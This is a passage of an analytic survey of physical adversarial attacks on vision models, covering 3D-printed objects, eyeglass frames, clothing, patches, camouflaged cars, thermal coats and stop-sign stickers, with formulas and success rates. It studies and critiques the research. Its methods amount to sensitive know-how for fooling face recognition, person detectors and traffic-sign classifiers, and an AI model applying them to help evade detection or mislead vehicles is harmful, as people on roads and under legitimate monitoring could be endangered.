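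| B | 70% | 65% | 60% | 65% | 69.25% |

An attacker who optimised for a single head-on photograph would choose A. If all three conditions are equally common, B is better by 20 percentage points.

The equal weights are only an assumption. At a door camera, people might stand close and face the lens in 90% of frames, with 5% in each of the other conditions. Pattern A would then succeed in 87.5% of frames, 18 points more than pattern B. But an attacker who chose A for the door and then used it at a roadside would succeed in only 45% of frames.

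A condition that the attacker left out is harder to notice. If B works in 5% of frames at dusk and the simulation never included dusk, neither average reflects that low rate.

### The 3D-printed turtle

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation against InceptionV3, a standard image classifier of the time, with target labels picked at random. They altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They also tested 200 pairs of a 3D model and a target label, rendering each in 100 poses. The average there was 83.4%, though results varied widely between pairs.

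They then made two objects on a commercial colour 3D printer, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. The printer's colours differed from one print to the next, so in the simulation they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They also simulated camera noise and lighting from half to twice the normal brightness. They took 100 photographs of each object.

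| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the shape and the printing did not cause the errors. Some of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver", which was the turtle's most frequent label after "rifle".

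The turtle's 82% is close to the simulated average of 83.4%, but this does not show that printing had little effect on the success rate. The simulated average covers 200 textures designed without accounting for printing and lighting errors, and Athalye and colleagues give no simulated rate for the two textures they printed. They also chose the camera positions by walking around the objects, and they do not claim that those positions were random.

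The simulated distances also varied little, with the farthest only 1.2 times the nearest. When a car approaches a sign from 40 metres to 10, the distance changes by a factor of four. The turtle is therefore good evidence that one object can fool a classifier from many sides, but weak evidence about an approach from far away.

### Printable colours and smooth patterns

EOT treats a printer's errors as random. A year earlier, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) had measured what their printer could reproduce and penalised patterns it could not. They wanted to fool face-recognition networks with printed spectacle frames. In a digital test, they succeeded in every trial by changing pixels across the whole face by an average of 1.7 each. However, printing and scanning a perturbation added an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so such a faint pattern was unlikely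 to survive. They therefore restricted the changes to the frames, allowed strong colours there and added two penalties.

The first is the non-printability score. For a pixel colour p̂ and a set P of printable colours, it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, taken over all p in P

and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. It represents the colour lost in printing. If p̂ matches any printable colour exactly, one factor is zero and so is the whole product. To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range, photographed it, and reduced more than 10,000 resulting colours to 30.

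Because the penalty multiplies a colour's distances from the printable colours, it mainly discourages extreme colours and barely affects moderate errors. With colour values between 0 and 1, a colour at distance 0.5 from all 30 printable colours scores 0.5³⁰, or about one billionth, while a colour at distance 1 from all of them scores 1.

The second penalty is total variation, which measures how abruptly a pattern r changes from one pixel to the next:

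TV(r) = Σ √( (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

Total variation is a proxy for the fine detail that a camera cannot record. If we count only pixels with a neighbour in both directions, a black-and-white checkerboard of 4 by 4 pixels has a total variation of 12.7, and a square of the same size with a black left half and a white right half has a total variation of 3. If each sensor cell averages a block of 2 by 2 pixels, the checkerboard becomes uniform grey, while the other square stays black and white.

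The full objective for impersonating a particular person c is to minimise

Σ loss(x + r, c) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over a set of photographs of the attacker. Using many photographs has a similar purpose to EOT's random transformations, but the variety is limited to what the attacker happened to photograph.

### The eyeglass-frame experiment

Three of the researchers wore the printed frames in front of one camera, which took 30 to 50 photographs per session, each counted as one trial. They attacked two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. A dodging attack succeeds if the network fails to recognise the wearer, and an impersonation attack succeeds if it identifies the wearer as one randomly chosen person. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also exceeds a threshold that an operator might reasonably set.

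| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C, larger frames | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the digital tests, frames had succeeded in every attempt on these two networks. In the physical tests, some impersonations still succeeded every time, but others mostly failed. Sharif and colleagues suggest that certain targets are especially hard for certain wearers to impersonate. The physical tests were also done under easy conditions, since the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows and kept a neutral expression.

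The dodging experiment had no control in which people wore frames with a harmless pattern, so its results mix the effect of the optimised colours with the effect of covering part of the face. This gap is serious because, in a separate digital test, Sharif and colleagues found that randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge Face++, a commercial recognition service, on several images. However, wearer C's first, smaller frames failed to dodge the 10-person network in every photograph, so optimised frames did not guarantee success. The impersonation results are more convincing because a random pattern is unlikely to produce one particular person's name repeatedly.

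### Masks, colour maps and cloth

Later attackers combined these ingredients. For a patch δ, a typical objective is to minimise

E[ loss( F( x ⊗ (1 − m) + t(δ) ⊗ m ) ) ] + κ₁ TV(δ) + κ₂ NPS(δ)

The mask m is 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere, and ⊗ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch replaces what lies beneath it, so it doesn't have to look like the original surface. eCampusOntario describes a sticker that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster. The sticker's designers optimised it over many backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations. For the spectacle frames, Sharif and colleagues used a frame-shaped mask, which they moved by up to three pixels and rotated by up to four degrees at each step.

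A colour map records which colour the printer produces for each colour requested. Sharif and colleagues applied theirs after the optimisation, requesting whichever colour would print closest to the one they wanted. An attacker can also put the map inside t, so that the optimiser works with printed colours from the start. A map corrects errors that repeat from print to print, but random colour changes are more suitable for errors that vary, such as those of the turtle's printer.

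Rotation and scaling cannot imitate the way cloth bends, so designers of adversarial clothing often add a thin-plate spline to t. The spline is a smooth warp that moves a set of control points to new positions and bends the surface between them as little as possible. The optimiser draws random warps to prepare the pattern for many different folds. In their survey, Wei, Pu and colleagues report that modelling the cloth raised one T-shirt design's success rate from 48% to 74% against the detector YOLOv2 and from 34% to 61% against the detector Faster R-CNN. They do not say what counted as a trial.

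### Patches built from clusters

Penalising total variation discourages all abrupt colour changes, including large, sharp edges that a camera could record from far away. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) instead constrain the patch to small regions of uniform colour, which survive resizing better than single pixels.

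At each training step, an algorithm called SLIC groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour, and every pixel takes the average colour of its group. The program then applies random transformations to the patch, pastes it onto photographs of people and measures how confidently a detector finds them. To improve the patch, the program works backwards through the grouping, giving each pixel the average gradient of its group while treating the groups as fixed. SLIC regroups the pixels at the next step, so the boundaries can move as the colours change, whereas earlier designs fixed them before training.

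In digital tests against YOLOv2, an older patch by Thys and colleagues reduced average precision from 100% to 25.0%, and the two cluster-based patches reduced it to 22.2% and 16.3%. A patch of random colours left it at 92.2%. The attack was weaker when a patch was clustered only after optimisation, with average precision at 30.6%, so the optimiser needs to take the clusters into account. Bagley and colleagues tried many numbers of clusters, and the two they chose may have benefited from luck, so the ranking is less certain than it looks.

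For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures under controlled lighting, at distances of 2 to 9 metres. The cluster-based patches usually lowered the detector's confidence more than the older patch did. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but the results jumped sharply between neighbouring distances. On real people, the patches failed in most cases involving movement or rotation. The screen made comparisons fairer because every patch appeared in exactly the same place, but it removed printing from the test, so the team dropped the non-printability score.

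Clusters help only up to a point, probably because the camera can't separate them at a distance. A square patch with 3,600 clusters has about 60 across its width. Suppose the patch is 40 centimetres wide and a camera with the specifications in the earlier stop-sign example films it, with each frame resized to 640 pixels across. At 2 metres the patch is about 126 pixels wide, so each cluster gets about two pixels in each direction. At 9 metres the patch is about 28 pixels wide, and each pixel mixes four or five clusters. Fewer, larger clusters would remain distinct from farther away, but in the digital tests patches with under 1,000 clusters were ineffective.

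### Patterns generated for each scene

A printed patch commits the attacker to one pattern for every scene. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DynamicPAE*, remove that restriction by giving the attacker a camera and a screen. A neural network G receives the attacker's view of the scene, P, and generates a pattern to suit it. Training minimises

E[ loss( F( X ⊕ (G(P), θ) ) ) ]

where X is the scene, θ is the placement of the patch and ⊕ means inserting the patch into the scene. This is the same kind of average that EOT uses, except that the optimiser now adjusts the network's weights instead of the colours of one pattern. The average is still necessary because the attacker does not know exactly how the victim's camera will see the screen.

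The random transformations make this training difficult. Hu and colleagues first measured the problem on patterns optimised separately for each image. Without random transformations, 128 optimisation steps reduced a detector's average precision to 3.4%. With them, it was still 50.4% after 128 steps and 27.0% after 2,048. The test with transformations also used more complex photographs, so the transformations may not explain the whole difference.

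For a generator, the same noise has a further consequence. Random changes in placement alter the gradients so much that they hide the smaller differences between scenes, and the network learned to produce nearly the same pattern every time. Hu and colleagues therefore gave it a second task, which was to reproduce the part of the image that the patch covers. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines the balance:

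λ · (attack loss) + (1 − λ) · (difference from the original image)

The second task depends directly on the scene, so training on it pushes the network to use its input. Adding this task improved the attack, even with λ set to 1 during testing. Average precision under attack fell from 65.6% to 26.3% for Faster R-CNN, and from 22.8% to 14.9% for a small version of YOLOv5.

In white-box digital tests, the generated patches lowered average precision by a mean of 58.8 percentage points, about twice as much as patches with a fixed pattern. A laptop took 11 milliseconds to generate each patch. There is much less physical evidence. Hu and colleagues describe a laptop prototype that evaded a detector where two fixed patches did not, but their main text gives no physical success rate. An attacker would also have to carry a lit screen, which is harder to hide or explain than a sticker.

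### What the optimisation cannot cover

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. The DynamicPAE experiments show how much the choice can matter. Hu and colleagues trained one generator with changes of position, size and flat rotation, and another with the same changes plus tilts of up to 30 degrees. In a 3D simulation not used to train either generator, the first hid its target in 69.3% of cases and the second in 93.3%. AdvReal, a competing patch that was trained in that simulation, reached 98.3% there but only 28.7% with small patches in a flat simulation. Differences in patch size and training images may explain part of that drop.

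Making a perturbation work under more varied conditions usually weakens it or requires it to be larger. When Hu and colleagues doubled the range of positions that the patch could occupy, the attack weakened, and average precision under attack rose from 14.9% to 28.5%. In the turtle study, solid objects that had to work from any angle needed perturbations about 100 times as large as flat images did. Training on varied conditions can also help, as the generator trained on tilts did better even in the flat simulation, 67.4% against 55.3%. No pattern can survive every transformation, and Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of replacing every pixel with a random value.

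Choosing the distribution well is difficult because the attacker has to model each condition. Scenes with complicated shapes and lighting need differentiable renderers, and the workings of a camera's image processor may be secret. Wei, Pu and colleagues note that designers often include scaling, rotation and brightness changes without knowing how much each contributes. The attacker can instead photograph the real object in many conditions and optimise over the photographs. This captures effects nobody thought to simulate, but Athalye and colleagues point out that it requires a large new set of photographs for every object.

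Most designers also sample each condition independently, although real conditions are correlated. A low sun brings orange light and long shadows, and haze reduces contrast more at long range. Independent sampling therefore produces too many rare combinations and too few common ones.

Finally, a perturbation that works well on average, or has a high success rate per frame, can still fail in a whole group of similar views, such as every view from closer than 15 metres. An attacker who needs to mislead a car throughout its approach would have to give those views extra weight or optimise for the worst case.

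## Experiments in simulators and rendered scenes

A renderer, a program that calculates an image from a description of a scene, can account for how a car door's shape, its paint and the position of the sun affect the appearance of a pattern on the door. Pasting a flat patch onto a stored photograph ignores most of these effects. Attackers use renderers to design patterns, and researchers use them to test patterns that nobody has built yet.

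### From texture to pixels and back

A typical scene description stores an object's shape as a mesh, a surface of small flat triangles. It stores the colours in a flat image called the texture, and a UV map links each point on the mesh to a point in that image. To calculate one pixel, the renderer finds the triangle nearest the camera at that position, a step called rasterisation. It then gets the colour at the matching point in the texture, usually by mixing the four closest texture pixels, or texels. A material function called the BRDF determines how much of the light from each direction the surface reflects towards the camera.

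For a matte surface lit by one lamp, the pixel's value is

I = L cos θ · (w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + w₃T₃ + w₄T₄)

where L is the lamp's brightness, θ is the angle between the light and a line perpendicular to the surface, the Ts are the texel values and the ws are the mixing weights, which add up to 1.

A differentiable renderer can also work backwards through this calculation. If g is the rate at which the attacked model's loss changes with the pixel's value, then by the chain rule the pixel adds g · L cos θ · w₁ to the gradient of the first texel. If g is 2, L is 1, θ is 60 degrees and w₁ is 0.4, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The program sums the contributions from every pixel in which the texel appears and changes the texel accordingly. A texel in deep shadow receives almost no gradient, and one on the far side of the car receives none.

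Shape is harder to differentiate than colour. When the edge of the car moves by a tenth of a pixel, an ordinary renderer usually produces the same image, but occasionally a whole pixel switches from car to background. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that makes this transition gradual. A simple version gives each pixel a coverage of 1/(1 + e^(−d/s)), where d is its distance inside the edge and s sets the softness. If s is half a pixel, a point half a pixel inside the edge counts as 73% car. The paper's renderer also blends surfaces at different depths instead of keeping only the nearest.

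With such gradients an attacker can adjust almost anything in the scene, but attacks most often alter textures. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 28 works, counts 15 that alter textures, 7 that alter geometry and 5 that alter an object's pose, but only two that alter the lighting and one that alters the sensor.

### Joining a game engine to a differentiable renderer

The most realistic driving simulators, including CARLA, run on game engines such as Unreal Engine. These engines are built to produce frames quickly, so they output the finished picture without the weights, angles and other intermediate values needed to compute a gradient. *DTA* (2022) describes the whole rendering process, including the texture lookup, as non-differentiable. For an object in a fixed pose, however, the obstacle is largely practical, since Athalye and colleagues calculated how each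 texel of their turtle contributed to each pixel.

*DTA* trains a neural network to imitate a photorealistic renderer, then takes gradients through the network instead of the renderer. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) argues that such a network does not actually render the object, so its predictions differ from the real output.

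*UnDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) keeps Unreal Engine and adds a second, differentiable renderer, Mitsuba. Unreal draws the scene with the current texture on the object, and the victim model processes the frames. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and passes it to Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object and camera in the same positions. Mitsuba carries the gradient back to the texture, the program updates the texture, and Unreal draws the scene again. The attacker can use any textured object, and the examples include a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella.

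The loss therefore comes from a fully lit picture, but the gradient passes through a simpler scene. The published conversion steps copy positions, orientations and camera settings into Mitsuba and do not mention lights. The resulting error may be tolerable, because projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the two attacks tested, normally uses only the sign of each gradient, and making the whole object brighter or darker leaves the signs unchanged. A missing shadow matters more, because it changes the weight of each part of each frame.

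Phute and colleagues attacked the DETR detector in a scene of a person walking in a park. Both of their accuracy measures were 100% before the attack.

| Attack | Share of colour range allowed | Classification accuracy | Detection, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78% | 23.8% | 29.5% |
| PGD | 100% | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 78% | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| Auto-PGD | 100% | 9.5% | 6.9% |

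Nobody built physical versions of the objects, and the test may have been small. Accuracies of 9.5%, 23.8% and 28.5% match 2, 5 and 6 correct answers out of 21, to within rounding. The comparison also lacks a random texture on the same object, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from putting any bright, busy object in the scene. The optimiser mainly changed the parts of the texture that the camera could see, so the texture might fail when seen from another side.

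The main argument for UnDREAM is that patches optimised without a scene's lighting weaken when they are rendered in that scene. The direct evidence is one illustrated example, in which a patch pasted over a marked area of the frame hides a person from the detector, but the detector finds the person when the engine draws the same patch as a properly lit surface. Phute and colleagues also cite a similar loss reported by Xu and colleagues. The claim is plausible, since shade alone can change every colour in a patch, but one example is not enough to estimate the size of the effect. A direct test would be to optimise one texture with the scene's lighting and another without it, allowing both the same changes, and compare them in the same lit frames.

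### A camouflaged car in CARLA and at 1:18 scale

Liu and colleagues developed a design in a simulator and then transferred it to a physical object. They used CARLA to get background images, along with the car's position and the lighting in each. Their differentiable renderer drew the car with the current texture in the same position and lighting, and the program pasted the car into the background.

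The program optimises the texture against four quite different detectors so that it might also fool others. Fooling different detectors often requires opposite changes to the same texel, so simply adding the four gradients would cancel these changes out. The program therefore divides the texture into blocks of 16 by 16 texels. In each block, it replaces the four gradients with four of equal length at right angles to one another, then adds them with more weight on the detectors that are still hard to fool. In simulation, this fooled the four detectors in 76.81% of cases, compared with 62.90% when the program treated the whole texture as one block.

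The smoothness penalty causes a second difficulty. It acts on the entire texture, while the detectors' gradients reach only the visible side of the car. Optimising the right-hand doors would gradually smooth away the pattern on the left, so Liu and colleagues freeze every texel hidden in the current view. They kept the penalty because removing it lowered the success rate to 63.67%.

The simulated views covered distances from 5 to 40 metres, camera elevations from 0 to 50 degrees, every side of the car and four kinds of daylight. The researchers used 60 locations for training and 20 for testing. An attack counted as successful on an image if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

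For the physical test, they covered a 1:18 factory-made model car with printed matte film and photographed it from various angles and distances.

| Detectors | Success in CARLA | Success on the model car | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.10 |
| Convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.32 |
| Vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.36 |

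The surrogates were the hardest group to fool, even though the texture was designed on them. Each row averages over different detectors, so the most likely reason is that some of the surrogates are more robust than the other detectors.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to CARLA's scenes, which do not precisely match the places where they photographed the model. This mismatch may well have contributed, but the printer, the film and the real camera changed along with the scenery, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. As future work, they propose reproducing the test site in the simulator, which would remove the difference in scenery.

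A small model also makes the physical test easier in some respects. At 1:18 scale, a camera 2.2 metres from the model has the same view as a camera 40 metres from a full-sized car, but haze has no noticeable effect on the colours over 2.2 metres. The researchers show detector confidence for a plain model car in example photographs, but they report no overall rate for that car or for one covered in a random pattern. Part of the 65 to 73% may therefore reflect how often detectors miss a model car covered in any busy film.

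### Temperature in place of colour

A thermal camera records heat radiation, so the brightness of a pixel depends mostly on the temperature of the surface, which a printer cannot reproduce. An attacker can insulate part of a surface, but the body underneath and the air outside determine how cold that part looks.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 6-centimetre squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, inside a coat. The squares appear black to a thermal camera, while the coat looks ordinary to the eye. The optimiser chose the position and angle of 36 squares. It had only 108 numbers to adjust, compared with 786,432 colour values in the texture of the camouflaged car, but a person can build the result with tape and thread.

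The researchers photographed people and clothing with a thermal camera, cut the photographs into parts, and fitted the parts to the flattened surfaces of the 3D models, because a normal 3D model converted to grey would have the wrong pattern of warm and cool areas. They made four versions of the clothing, for day and night, indoors and outdoors. During optimisation, the program switched between these versions, shifted each square by up to half a centimetre, and varied the viewing angle, background and brightness. The renderer was differentiable, so the program could compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to each square's position and angle.

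The physical test used eight volunteers, who turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The researchers took 6,000 images from 100 videos, a third for each type of clothing. Each person in each image counts as one trial, and the attack succeeds if the detector YOLOv9 misses that person.

| Clothing | Simulation | Real, indoors | Real, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
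| 36 squares placed at random | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| 36 squares in optimised positions | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The optimised coat lost 6 points indoors and nearly 10 outdoors, while the random coat lost 12 and 15. The optimised layout's advantage over the random one was 48 points in simulation and about 54 in both real settings, so the benefit of choosing the positions carried over fully to the real settings. The effect of having cold squares anywhere on the coat shrank. The comparison is not exact, because the simulated camera stood between 2.5 and 5 metres away and the real one up to 7. It is still much stronger evidence than a single success rate, and the model-car study has no equivalent comparison.

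The coat did worse in conditions that the simulation had not included. The simulated person stood with arms hanging, and real volunteers in that posture evaded the detector in 81.06% of images. When they crossed their arms over the squares, the rate fell to 60.79%. The rate also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hot weather weakens the attack, because above about 30°C the squares are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades.

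Switching detectors lowered the attack's success rate more than moving from simulation to a real coat did. The layout designed on YOLOv9 fooled another detector, DINO, in only 26.27% of simulated cases and 18.55% of real ones. A layout designed on three detectors together raised these rates to 70.49% and 57.29%, but the 13-point drop from simulation to reality was larger than the drop on YOLOv9.

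### Simulation as a proxy for the road

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for simulation because it allows control over test conditions. Real tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can photograph two patches outdoors in exactly the same light and from the same angle. The paper illustrates the problem with comparison photographs in which the viewing angles and shadows differ. Such differences can change the result, since an unusual view can cause an error without any attack. According to *RenderBender*, Alcorn and colleagues found that the classifier InceptionV3 failed on 97% of the possible poses of familiar objects.

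A simulator can repeat each view exactly and change only the adversarial pattern. Lian and colleagues imported published attack patterns into the CARLA simulator and rendered 7,200 matched images for each, along with clean and random-noise versions. Their benchmark covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, with more than 8,000 evaluations. They define an attack's success rate as the proportional fall in the detector's score, so an attack that cuts the share of cars detected from 80% to 40% has a success rate of 50%.

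The best attacks on vehicle detectors exceeded 70%, but others stayed below 20%, as did most attacks on person detectors. Newer detectors resisted most of the vehicle attacks, and attacks often performed worse than originally reported. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the stronger detectors and the wider range of conditions. Both explanations are reasonable, and testing a few outdoor photographs on one old detector could not have revealed either effect.

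These results describe patterns simulated in CARLA. A low score for a clothing pattern could mean that the pattern is weak from most angles, as Lian and colleagues believe, or that the simulated clothing does not look and fold like the real garment. Only a matched physical test could show which. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) reports a similar limitation. Its renderer cannot bend or stretch an object, so results on soft targets may differ considerably in reality.

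The general objection to simulation is that a simulator tests only the physics it contains. *RenderBender* finds that current attacks vary lighting and cameras in basic ways and neglect realistic shadows, lens distortion, focus and exposure. Phan and colleagues found that changing the image processor removed most of an attack's success, an effect that a simulation without a realistic processor would also miss. Lian and colleagues themselves call the usual simulated variations simplistic and want more accurate models of how a pattern is transferred from a file to an object and then to an image.

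Physics missing from a simulator can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. A patch that works in simulation may fail in real shade that the simulator leaves out, and errors in generated images can count as successful attacks, as probably happened in the CADE experiments. An optimiser makes overestimates worse because it searches for any pattern that works in the simulator, including patterns that depend on the simulator's mistakes.

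The two studies with physical tests give a rough idea of the loss between a simulation and a physical test that resembles it. The drop was 6 to 11 points for the detectors that the designers attacked directly. Those figures come from a model car and from people turning on the spot a few metres away, so they provide little evidence about a full-sized vehicle at speed.

Testing a pattern in a second renderer before building it takes little effort. *RenderBender* describes several attacks that researchers designed in one renderer and tested in another, such as Blender or Unity. A pattern can do far worse in a second simulation than in the one that produced it, as the AdvReal patch did. A pattern that works in both renderers does not depend on the errors of a single program, though it may still depend on something that both leave out.

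## Laboratory experiments with printed and built objects

Printing and photographing a pattern tests it with a real printer, real light and a real lens, including any errors a renderer leaves out. The earliest experiments used flat paper indoors. Later ones moved to road signs, clothing and a robot's table, where experimenters have less control.

### Photographs of printed images

Before 2016, no one knew whether a small perturbation to an image would still fool a classifier after the image was photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They altered photographs to fool the classifier Inception v3, printed altered and unaltered versions on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. They worked in normal indoor light and pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, but did not carefully control the distance,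 angle or lighting.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compared three ways of computing the perturbation, none of which took printing into account. The fast method computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, ε. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

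Each row of the table is based on 102 randomly chosen images, with ε measured on a scale of 0 to 255. The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that fail once the image is photographed, meaning the classifier gives the right label again.

| Method | ε | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Destruction rate |
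|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast | 4 | 33.3% | 72.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Basic iterative | 4 | 12.7% | 63.7% | 48.0% | 52.4% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 9.8% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The least-likely-class method was the strongest attack on digital image files but the weakest on photographs of printed images. With ε at 16, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. Accuracy on photographs of unaltered prints was 71.1%, so the perturbation lowered it by only 11 points. The fast method lowered it by 43 points.

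Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods depend on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography destroy. In a second experiment they used only images that the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence. The destruction rate for the basic iterative method at ε = 16 rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, although these images should have been the most reliable for an attacker. Digital tests on 1,000 images also support the explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of the iterative ones.

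The experiment also removed most of the effects of distance and angle. Each page had QR codes in its corners, and software used them to straighten the photograph and cut out each picture at its original size. The classifier therefore received almost the same view every time, apart from changes in colour and sharpness. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), notes that these prints seem to work only directly in front of the camera, when light, distance and angle vary little.

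Faint perturbations can survive printing if the attacker designs them for it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) computes the attack's loss from the classifier's predictions on photographed prints instead of files. A straight-through estimator then passes the gradient back to the file as if the printer and camera had changed nothing. The test used six images and 113 photographs from one phone. Ordinary attacks with ε up to 16 failed after printing, but the modified attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. The sample is small, but the results suggest that subtle perturbations fail mainly because attackers don't account for the printer and camera.

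### Stop signs at two distances

A camera on a car cannot rely on QR codes to undo changes in distance. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that these changes would defeat the attacks of the time. They cropped stop signs out of 100 photographs they had taken from a car window. They altered each crop in three ways to hide it from the detector YOLO, and printed the unaltered and altered versions on A4 paper. The perturbations were much stronger than in the earlier experiment, with an ε of 51 for the fast method. They photographed each print with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

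| Version of the sign (100 prints each) | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, a slower optimiser | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres none had a visible effect, but the detector also missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. The distances were also short. If the sign fills the width of the page, 0.5 and 1.5 metres are equivalent to viewing a full-sized, 30-inch-wide sign from about 1.8 and 5.4 metres.

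Some patterns did not weaken with distance. Lu and colleagues altered 30 more signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, then also tested the prints on YOLO. With the fast method, detection fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They attribute the effect at the longer distance to the method's coarser pattern, which remains visible from farther away. They claim more generally that each pattern works best at a particular distance and weakens when closer or farther away.

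They also attached poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with the webcam on the windscreen. The detector processed two frames per second. It had to be closer to recognise the printed signs, altered or not, than to recognise a real one, and it rarely misread the altered ones. Its clearest mistake was labelling one of them a sports ball for two frames. The team concluded that a car could still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames. At 36 km/h, however, two frames per second means one frame every 5 metres, so the test could have missed errors confined to a shorter stretch of road.

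The evidence on angles comes from a single altered print, which the detector labelled a toilet at one angle from about 20 centimetres away. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a simple test. They also say that their attack needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to the stop sign, which may have weakened it.

### Stickers designed on photographs of real signs

All the patterns in that study were designed for one image at a time. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed theirs for many images at once. They photographed road signs at different distances and angles and in different light, and added random crops and brightness changes in software. They then minimised

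λ ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(δ) + E[ loss( F(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y* ) ]

The mask M confines the perturbation δ to the area of the stickers. NPS is the non-printability score, and y* is the label the attacker wants. The function Tᵢ moves and rotates the perturbation to match the sign in photograph xᵢ. Because the average is over photographs, it includes real lighting and camera effects that nobody had to model.

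To decide where to put the stickers, they first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. The remaining changes showed where the classifier was most vulnerable. They placed the mask there, shaped it to look like graffiti, and optimised again.

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" describes attacks on two road-sign classifiers that the research team had built, one trained on American signs and one on German signs. The laboratory tests used fixed distances and angles, and for the road tests the team drove a car towards the sign in uncontrolled conditions. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the American-sign classifier output the attacker's label in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from the moving car. Against the German-sign classifier, stickers succeeded in 80% of stationary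 conditions and 87.5% of video frames. A poster covering the whole sign succeeded in every test against the American-sign classifier.

These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because the two teams tested different claims. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers that receive a cropped and resized image of the sign. Cropping and resizing remove most of the change in apparent size, much as the QR codes did for the printed pages. A detector has to find the sign in the full frame, and the box it estimates around the sign is not very accurate. Lu and colleagues mostly attacked a detector, using patterns made for a single view, whereas Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers with patterns made for many views. Neither experiment shows whether the model or the design method explains the difference in results.

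Later work in 2017 partly answered this. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a second paper by Lu's group found that the sticker attacks did not fool the best detectors, which suggests that the choice of model mattered. In December, within five months of the group's claim that there was no need to worry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Its examples included physical objects, but the patterns needed large perturbations.

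### Held boards and clothing

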